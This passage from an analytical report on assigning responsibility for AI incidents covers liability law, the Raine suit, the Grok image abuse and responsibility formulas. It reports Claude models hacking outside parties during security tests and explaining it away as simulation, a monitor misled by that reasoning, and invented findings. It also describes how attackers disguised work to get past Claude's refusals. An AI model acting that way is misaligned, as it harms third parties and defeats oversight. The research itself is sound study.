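The rule is less severe than it looks, because it applies only to defective products. A product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use and its resistance to attack. The attack therefore matters at an earlier stage, in deciding whether the product was defective. A developer facing a prompt-injection claim will argue that every language model can fall for planted text, so nobody is entitled to expect one that never does. A claimant will reply that, in that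 case, the developer should not have connected the model to the heating. The developer can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, which might cover a new type of attack but not a variation on a familiar one.

Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A car dealership could not claim for embarrassment. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image would need to show medically recognised psychological harm, because an invasion of privacy alone is not enough.

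### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and nobody stepped in. They also later alleged that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on such conversations to keep people using the product.

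In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and pleaded that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred people under 18 from using the product without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than a hundred times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

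The plea depends on Adam having provoked the failure, and the evidence for that is mixed. He did get past refusals by saying that he was writing a story. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT had itself told him that it could discuss the subject for "writing or world-building". If that is right, the product suggested the workaround he used. OpenAI also acknowledged, soon after the family sued, that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations, which would be a failure in extended use whether or not the user was trying to trick it.

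Hart and Honoré's rule helps OpenAI little here, because a distressed sixteen-year-old is a weak example of someone acting freely. The plea's claim that the misuse was unforeseeable is the hardest to defend, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognise suicidal users and direct them to help long before Adam died. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and should therefore count as the sole cause. OpenAI may do better arguing that ChatGPT's warnings and Adam's earlier illness weaken the causal link. It could also ask for reduced damages on the ground that he shared the fault, as the London police did successfully in Reeves.

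No court seems to have ruled on the misuse defence yet, so both accounts remain allegations. OpenAI also faces many more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate complaints by eight American states and five more by private plaintiffs, all from mid-October 2026.

The case gives coders reason to be wary of the word "misuse". A company can use it both for a criminal who spends days defeating a filter and for a suffering child who breaks an age limit. Coders who filled in the intent field from the company's wording would code the two alike.

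### The Grok images

In late 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gained image editing on X, a social network that, like xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's group of companies. Users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 at least. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI).

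X held users responsible from the start. In January, it said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, as reported in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man already arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, accusing him of engineering prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as apparently the first case of an AI company suing a user over its own system's output. xAI has brought at least three such suits.

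Its critics answer that most users had almost no safeguards to defeat. Virginia, one of two states that sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, makes this argument, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Virginia alleges that the company removed safeguards standard elsewhere in the industry, marketed a "spicy mode", and gave Grok written instructions to "assume good intent" and not to treat the word "girl" as a sign that someone was under age. It argues that limiting image editing to paying customers only made the abuse profitable, and says the weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature." SpaceXSI calls the material abhorrent, says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and wants the people who try to make such images prosecuted.

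Vergnolle adds evidence about what the company expected. X has published three yearly reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, and none of them assessed Grok. One described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated the risk of its spread as low. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while the product had tens of millions of monthly users.

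Users provoked Grok in two ways. Some typed a plain request and Grok complied. Others traded jailbreak prompts to get around what limits it had, and Virginia says the company was slow to block these prompts. In both cases the user asked for the picture and deserves blame for it. The company's defence is reasonable for the jailbreaks but very weak for the plain requests, because a plain request shows what the product does when nobody tricks it. According to a Reuters investigation cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Grok complied even when users said that the person in the picture had not consented. A database that recorded only "malicious user" for all of these images would not show which ones Grok had produced without a jailbreak.

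#### Where the cases stand

| Proceeding | Aimed at | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | X | Opened 26 January 2026, no decision by 3 December |
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | X | Opened 12 January, no provisional finding by 14 October |
| UK Information Commissioner | X and xAI | Opened 3 February |
| High Court claim by the British MP Jess Asato | xAI | Under way in July |
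| Virginia and Oregon, under consumer protection law | Musk's companies | Filed 23 November |
| xAI's own suits | Users | At least three filed |

The regulators are examining the company's precautions and leaving individual users to the police. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that by October its inquiry had narrowed to X's duty to protect people from illegal content, after X fixed a separate problem with age checks. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Asato, who says Grok made sexualised images of her, wants a court to order permanent safeguards.

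Under British law, too, responsibility for a picture can depend on something that has little to do with who caused it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act covers images that users can share with one another. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where Grok's pictures appeared in public, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app, even though the same prompt could produce the same picture in both places. Three days after that explanation was published, creating an intimate image of someone without consent, or asking for one, became a crime in its own right. For a while, a person who typed the request into the app was committing an offence, but Ofcom had no power over the company that fulfilled it.

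### Whether the cheapest preventer should pay

Lawyers who study economics have a different way to settle these disputes, one that gives little weight to moral blame. In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so, which keeps the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible.

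Taken literally, the argument makes the abuser responsible. A man who wants a fake nude of a stranger can prevent the harm at no cost by not asking for one. But stopping him through the law requires finding him, proving what he did and collecting money from him, which is difficult if he lives abroad or has none. The fair comparison is between the cost of stopping users from abusing the system and the cost of getting the developer to prevent the abuse.

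In a hypothetical example, users make 10,000 abusive images a year and each does $1,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A filter costs $2 million a year and stops 90% of the images. It also refuses 100,000 harmless requests, each worth $10 to the person who made it.

Gain from the filter: $9 million − $2 million − $1 million = $6 million

Suppose that taking a thousand offenders to court costs $3 million and deters half the abuse.

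Gain from the lawsuits: $5 million − $3 million = $2 million

Society can have both the filter and lawsuits, though the filter is the better investment if only one is possible. With the filter running, $1 million of harm remains. Suing a hundred of the offenders who still get through would cost $300,000, and if that again deterred half the abuse, it would prevent $500,000 of harm. The argument therefore supports holding both the developer and the abuser responsible.

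The result depends heavily on the cost of refusing harmless requests. If each wrongful refusal cost $70 instead of $10, the filter would have no net benefit. Almost nobody has a good reason to undress a real person in an image without consent, so refusing too many of these requests does little harm, and the case for making Grok's developer pay is strong. But students and nurses ask many of the same chemistry questions as poisoners, and a developer that had to pay for every poisoning might refuse to answer any of them.

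Developers can reasonably object that if a company pays whenever someone abuses its product, it bears the cost of other people's crimes, and the criminals may conclude that nobody will pursue them. Such a rule is also somewhat distasteful because it treats a person who sets out to humiliate a classmate as a natural hazard that developers must guard against. And if abusers could collect damages themselves, the rule would invite fraud, since someone could jailbreak a chatbot, follow its dangerous advice and then claim compensation from the developer.

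The last danger is real, but Article 13 makes it easy to contain. A court can refuse compensation to a claimant whose own fault contributed to the damage, while a stranger whom the abuser hurt still recovers in full. Few people would have sympathized with Bakke if he had sued for his Tahoe. The rule is weaker for claimants like the Raines, because "fault" has to cover both a swindler and a sick teenager. If a court measured fault by a company's terms of use, most of the loss would fall on the people least able to avoid it.

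The worry that developer liability would encourage criminals is less persuasive. Making a developer pay does not excuse the user's crime, as xAI's suits and the new British offence show. Few abusers would be deterred by knowing that their victim might get nothing from the company. Liability is more likely to change the developer's incentives. A filter costs the developer money and perhaps some customers, and if users bear all the liability, installing one saves it nothing. If Virginia is right that permissiveness was a selling point for Grok, xAI also had a reason to leave the filter out.

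To apply Calabresi's test, a court would still have to know what a safeguard costs, how many attacks it stops and how many honest users it obstructs, and the developer holds nearly all of those figures. The new Directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. People who compile incident databases have no such power, so they can rarely tell which party could have prevented a failure most cheaply. They can, however, record whether the user made a plain request or overcame a refusal, and whether anyone had already reported the trick.

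## Testing what the provocation contributed

Courts and database editors both rely on the but-for test, which does not work when several people could each have provoked the same failure. Suppose ten users separately send a chatbot the same jailbreak on the same day, and each gets the recipe for a poison. If any one of them had not sent the jailbreak, the chatbot would still have given out the recipe that day, so none of the ten is a but-for cause. Yet there would have been no failure if none of them had sent it. The design flaw that the jailbreak exploits is a but-for cause, because without it nobody would have got the recipe.

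### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no question with a degree. On their account, a factor can be a cause even if the outcome would depend on it only after some other changes to the situation. They count the fewest other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive, call that number k, and set the factor's degree of responsibility at:

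1 / (k + 1)

The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one supporter could have changed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote could change the result, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

In the poison example, nine users would have to stay away before the tenth became decisive, so each user gets 1/10. The flaw is already decisive, so it gets 1. With a thousand users, each would get 1/1,000 and the flaw would still get 1. The figures for the ten users and the flaw add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole.

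The answer depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. About thirty of the attempts Fullpath counted on the dealership's chatbot succeeded. If the outcome is that the chatbot said something silly, and a different person made each successful attempt, each person's score is about 1/30. If the outcome is the offer of a Tahoe for one dollar, Chris Bakke's score is 1.

The score also depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. Suppose the first user posts the recipe online, and the other nine, who would have posted it themselves, see it there and don't bother. Only the first user caused the recipe to become public. That user scores 1 if the analyst may imagine the other nine not posting it even if the first user hadn't, and 1/10 otherwise. Chockler and Halpern let analysts exclude contingencies they consider unreasonable, so two careful analysts could give the same user very different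 scores.

Their measure of blame also accounts for what a person believed before acting. A person's degree of blame is their expected degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible. For example, if one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman who holds it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

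Now suppose that a developer releases the flawed chatbot believing that there is an 80% chance of somebody trying the jailbreak, and that any attempt will work. If somebody tries, the release has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the harm. If nobody tries, there is no harm and the degree is 0:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

A developer that had never thought about jailbreaks would get a blame of 0, which seems too generous. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem with a doctor who does not know about a drug's well-documented side effects. The doctor's actual beliefs give a blame of 0, but a lawyer could argue that the court should use the beliefs the doctor ought to have had. By that standard, a developer releasing a chatbot today would be judged as if it were nearly certain that people will try to jailbreak it.

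Oddly, the formula gives users less blame when they know that others are trying too. A user who thinks nobody else is trying gets a blame of 1, while one who knows of nine others gets 1/10. Few people would accept that as a moral judgement, and Chockler and Halpern do not offer it as one. They deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives. A criminal and a safety tester who send the same prompt with the same beliefs therefore get the same score. So do a developer who could have fixed the flaw in an afternoon and one who had no known way to fix it.

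*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes a more technical objection. In its example, parties 1 and 3 can be responsible together, and so can parties 2 and 3. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though party 3 belongs to both pairs. The paper proposes using the Shapley value instead, which averages the difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could join. In the poison example, this gives the developer of the flaw 10/11, or about 91%, and each user 1/110, or just under 1%. These shares add up to 1, but they also depend on the number of users. With a single user, the developer and the user get half each.

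*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that experiments have found the degree of responsibility to match people's judgements roughly and qualitatively. The match is probably worse for deliberate acts, since Carro and Lagnado's participants still gave the top rank to the user who ordered the hack when they thought he made less difference to the outcome.

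### Robust causes

We can also compare causes by how special the circumstances must be for each to have its effect. A causal link is robust if the effect would still follow after many changes in the background conditions. A cause that works only under contrived conditions explains less, because the conditions provide most of the explanation.

If a chatbot gives out a recipe only after one exact wording, six hours of pressure and a lucky sample, the tester's effort explains much of the result. The chatbot's own weakness explains more when any of a dozen different tricks would produce the same recipe, and it then hardly matters which trick came first. The dealership's chatbot was closer to this second case.

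Whether a provocation counts as contrived depends on what it is compared with. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal or typical. Bakke's instruction was abnormal for a car buyer but quite normal for a public website that a viral post had just made famous. A developer who defends a product by calling the provocation abnormal is comparing it with the behavior of ordinary customers.

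These measures are all hard to apply to a news report, because a coder would have to know what the system would have done if somebody had asked differently. Researchers with access to the system can test this by changing either the provocation or the model, keeping the other fixed, and counting how often the failure recurs.

### Four incidents during security tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. It found three incidents and reported them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), then found a fourth in August. In each incident, a Claude model was taking a "capture the flag" test, in which it had to break into a computer and retrieve secret information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment,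 which an outside partner had built, gave it access.

| Model | What it did | How the episode ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system after accidentally cutting off its own target | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered the systems of a real company whose name matched the fictional target's | It lost access, in the run studied most closely |
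| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated party's system after its own target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The testers provoked these events by telling the models to hack something, but they did not tell the models to hack strangers. The dispute is over how much to attribute the hacking of strangers to the test rather than to the models.

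On 30 July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to the test, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that surrounds the model in a test. Anthropic argued that the models had a false belief that was arguably reasonable, since the prompt had told them they were offline and such tests often contain realistic details. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

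By 31 August, the company's position had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, but still held that the test's design had contributed. Nine days later, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) presented the evidence for the two alignment problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could hurt someone.

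Anthropic both developed and tested the models, so neither account absolves it. But the July account is more comfortable for a company that sells the models, because closing a network connection is easier than changing a model's disposition. Anthropic moved towards the less comfortable account, which is a reason to take its evidence seriously.

### What changed Anthropic's mind

The July account attributed the models' behavior mainly to a false belief. If this account was right, a fair reading of the evidence should have supported the belief, and the models should have behaved differently when the evidence changed. Researchers at Anthropic tested both predictions.

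In the first test, each response that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was using was shown, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged only three of them, about 1%, that way. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The gap was smaller for the research model over the stretch in which it was actively checking whether the internet was real. Fresh copies judged 66% of the responses from that stretch to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% for the model at the time.

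Part of the gap is innocent. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each item looked real, while the original model had to raise the matter itself. The original had also read a prompt saying it was offline, and anyone who trusts such a statement should discount a realistic detail. But they should not discount a long series of them. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each independent clue is twice as likely on the real internet. After seven clues, the real internet is the better bet:

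2⁷ = 128, which is more than 99

Clues in a well-made simulation are not independent, so a real case would take more than seven clues. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and never ran a systematic check.

#### Resampling

Testing the second prediction required resampling. Researchers return to a chosen point in the recorded episode, alter the evidence shown to the model, let it continue many times, and compare the results with those from the unaltered record. This is in effect a but-for test that produces a rate instead of a yes or no. It resembles Ward and colleagues' test for intent, which also depends on whether behaviour changes when the situation does.

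Adding stronger signs of the real internet when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It kept going outside the test in about 45% of reruns with or without the added signs. Because weakening its false belief that the target wasn't real barely changed what it did, that belief explains less of its behavior than it seemed to in July.

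When the researchers made a blunter edit, inserting a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 dropped its original route in every rerun, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model indifferent to real victims would have ignored that line too. Together, the two results fit a model that avoids harm when it is undeniable but assumes its actions are harmless when there is any doubt.

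Other edits showed that the three models went wrong for different reasons:

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | It still engaged the company's system in 67% of reruns, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | The rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of that was only reading |
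| Opus 4.7 | Added a firmer note in the user's turn | The rate fell to 0% |
| Research model | Made the real company look fictional | It stopped in no reruns, against 5.5% before |
| Research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | It stopped in every rerun |
| Research model | Allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty | It gave up in every rerun, soon after its target shut down |

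Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real and assumed it had permission, so evidence about whether the company was real was irrelevant. The research model would have quit if the test had offered a way out. To prevent a repeat, a tester would need to make authorisation clearer for Opus 4.7 and give the research model a way to quit.

The 5.5% in the table also undercuts the most hopeful part of the July report, that the research model stopped in the only run on record. When Anthropic replayed the model from the same point for up to ten more actions, it stopped about one time in eighteen. It might still have stopped later, but Anthropic does not know how likely that was. The original transcript alone could not show whether the model stopped reliably or by chance.

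The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, it never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. The edits and simulated responses may look slightly wrong to the model. The reruns also start after the model has already done questionable things, so some of the misbehaviour may just continue what is in the transcript. Another language model grades most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, which is sensible because a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other.

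#### Questions and internal evidence

Researchers can also interrupt a recorded episode and ask the model what it thinks it is doing. Just after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged in as many as 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when the software went online, even though the evidence that it was affecting real systems had grown.

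When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it took the admission back and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or cut back. It also admitted possible harm more often in a note that researchers described as private, at 27% against 13%. The wording of a question can change the answer considerably, so these figures are better evidence of inconsistency than of what the model believed.

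Opus 4.7 backed down more easily. It claimed to have authorisation in 75% of its answers, but when the researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover a real company.

Finally, the researchers used tools that turn a model's internal activity into words. At 234 points in the episode, Mythos 5's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated. At 44 of those points, the tools picked up a signal in its internal activity that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce descriptions that match nothing in the model, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own.

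The company wrote that, in hindsight, "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The July report had relied on the model's own account of its reasons.

### How often it happens again

A rerun from the middle of one episode cannot show how a model behaves in general. Anthropic therefore built simulated tests that copied the main features of the incidents, including a task with no solution inside the permitted scope, and gave them to eight models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%.

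The models failed at substantially different rates in the same set-up, so the set-up alone does not explain the behaviour. Mythos 5 had a disposition towards it that most of the others had to a much smaller degree. But every model failed at least once, so the set-up also contributed.

The company warns against reading these rates as forecasts. An automated tester was trying to bring out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. The effect of the simulation itself is harder to remove, because in every run with severe harm the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. A model that does something only because it has correctly recognised a simulation may be harmless outside one. The July incidents are the best reply to that defence, because Mythos 5 gave the same reason then and was wrong.

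Two other simulations tested how far the disposition extends. In ordinary programming and data tasks that the models could not finish without leaving a closed environment, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The behaviour therefore also occurs in tests that don't ask for hacking. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a higher rate in this simulation, at 70%, although the company's summary calls Mythos 5 the worst of its released models across all the simulations.

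The remaining simulation was a simplified version of the Hugging Face breach. No released Claude model attacked in any run, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable scoring attacked in 38% of runs. Because the scenario was the same and the training differed, this is good evidence that training can create a disposition to attack, but it does not show that the same kind of training explains what OpenAI's models did.

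### The part left to the test

Anthropic still names the misconfiguration as the "proximate cause" and believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed. It has not divided responsibility into percentages, and Chockler and Halpern's formula would not help it do so. The formula would give both the misconfiguration and the model's behavior a degree of responsibility of 1, because either a sealed environment or a model that stayed within its task would have prevented the harm.

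In late July, Mythos 5 also targeted outsiders in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which had allowed internet access on purpose. The model's behaviour therefore did not depend on the misconfiguration, though the misconfiguration was necessary for the harm in Anthropic's cases.

Irregular, the outside partner, built the environments. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about it until the review. Both could have checked the connections beforehand or read the logs sooner. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a decision about who should act, and outsiders can't tell from it how much of the mistake was Irregular's.

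Anthropic's prompts contributed by not stating which systems were off limits and by wrongly telling the model that it had no internet access. The company now asks testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the false statement gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as fake. In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The experiment with reminders makes that doubtful for Mythos 5, at least if the statement appears only at the start of an hours-long run.

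The missing safeguards are a less informative but-for cause. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three main incidents, but within the first few pages of text, because the task itself was hacking. A tester measuring hacking ability has to turn them off. A separate check that judges each action before it runs would probably have prevented harm in two of the three cases.

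A monitor that reads records afterwards did worse. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to find nothing wrong. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with early versions of some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and one version without them. It released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, researchers continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with more such exercises. That copy averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake, though it has not found a single root cause. For anyone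 deciding what to change, knowing about this training decision is more useful than the finding that the model was reckless, because people could make the decision differently.

### The British and American cases

The test at AISI comes closest to a controlled comparison, because seven models took the same challenge under similar conditions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs, ten of which included actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number for Mythos 5:

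| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against outsiders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. A single bad run could therefore have led to others. Even so, the table shows that open internet access and missing filters were not enough to produce the behaviour in most models.

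UK AISI accepts that its own choices played a part. It had switched off the filters, had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still targeted outsiders.

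*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a later resampling study. Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so the software periodically replaces the record of the task with a summary. The researchers edited that summary just before the model's most serious act, an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation.

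After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that going ahead would hurt a real person and was out of scope. After all 16 edits, it still went ahead in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked anyway in 3 of 25 samples.

This result is harsher than Anthropic's, in which one plain statement was enough to make the model abandon its route. The edited summary contained contradictory statements, which may have made it easier for Mythos 5 to choose the convenient one. Six of the seven models in the study often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. For some of them, this gap between what they said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

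The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. A model that recognises a test may behave worse than it would in real use because it thinks its victims are fake, or better because it thinks examiners are watching. The researchers advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has mentioned a simulation.

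Unlike the models in the other cases, OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw to escape an environment that was meant to be sealed. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that people lump the incidents together. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he distinguishes OpenAI's escape from the accidental connections at Anthropic and Meta and from AISI's deliberate one. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he says.

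Martin is right that real-time monitoring could have cut short all of these episodes, but that doesn't show that poor monitoring explains them. If seven visitors were given the same unlocked door and one walked through it far more often than the rest, a guard would have stopped that visitor, but an investigator would still want to know why that visitor behaved differently.

### What outsiders have checked

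Nearly all of this evidence comes from organisations that ran the tests, and much of it from the company that sells the model. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement covered an initial eight weeks, which the two could extend. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

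METR does not seem to have published findings on either set of incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, relied solely on Anthropic's own August risk report, though readers could easily mistake it for those findings. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

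Anthropic has released a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 episode, so outsiders can check whether the model ignored obvious signs and whether the company's quotations are fair. To repeat the resampling, they would also need access to the same model with its filters switched off, which Anthropic has good reason not to grant.

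## How the coding changes the lessons

Most people who look up an incident draw their lessons from a few codes rather than from a resampling study, so the choice of coding scheme can lead them to quite different remedies. Six events show these differences, and three of them need a fuller account first: Tay, a spying campaign that used Claude, and a support chatbot that gave away Instagram accounts.

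### Tay

Microsoft released Tay in March 2016 to engage young Twitter users through "playful conversation", according to The Drum's *Microsoft's artificial Twitter bot stunt backfires as trolls teach it racist statements* (2016). Tay learned from the people who wrote to it, and some of them fed it racist material. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. That is about 100 a minute, far more than any person could have checked.

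Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". This explanation was fairly complete because it covered both the provocation and the weakness, whereas commentators tended to pick one. Among the 28 reports that the AI Incident Database attaches to the incident, Wired blamed readers for Tay's behaviour in a headline, while the designer Caroline Sinders called Tay an example of bad design. Microsoft later brought Tay back briefly, but the bot tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police and went offline again, which suggests that the first crowd of trolls was not the only problem.

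Using their first taxonomy, CSET's annotators assigned Tay all three available types of failure: it did not do what its designers wanted, it became unsafe because of its inputs, and nobody could adequately monitor or control it while it ran. Editors have since cleaned up the AI Incident Database's *Taybot* page, which now lists Tay only as an implicated system and Microsoft as its developer and deployer. The page still lists Twitter users only as the harmed party.

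### A spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

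Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers disguised it. They claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. They also built software that split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless individually, such as scanning a network or testing a password.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the victim's network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. But people chose the targets and decided when to start an attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. A coder would therefore name the AI as the main cause if judging by effort, but the people if judging by decisions. Carro and Lagnado's participants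 would probably name the people, since they gave a man who ordered a bank hack a higher score for cause than the AI that planned it.

Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. If a coder entered only "the AI failed", nobody could tell whether Claude had helped the attackers by failing to refuse or hindered them by inventing findings.

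The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page lists Anthropic as the developer. Its three deployer entries all seem to describe the same attackers, so anyone counting deployers would count them three times. The page includes the attackers' own software among the implicated systems but doesn't list the attackers as developers, although they built it. This omission matters for prevention because Anthropic can change Claude but not the attackers' software.

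Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and improved its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the campaign's methods have since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals, and that anyone can download software that does much the same job. Banning an attacker's account is also a weak remedy when the attacker can use someone else's. One attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to go after further victims.

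### A support chatbot that gave away accounts

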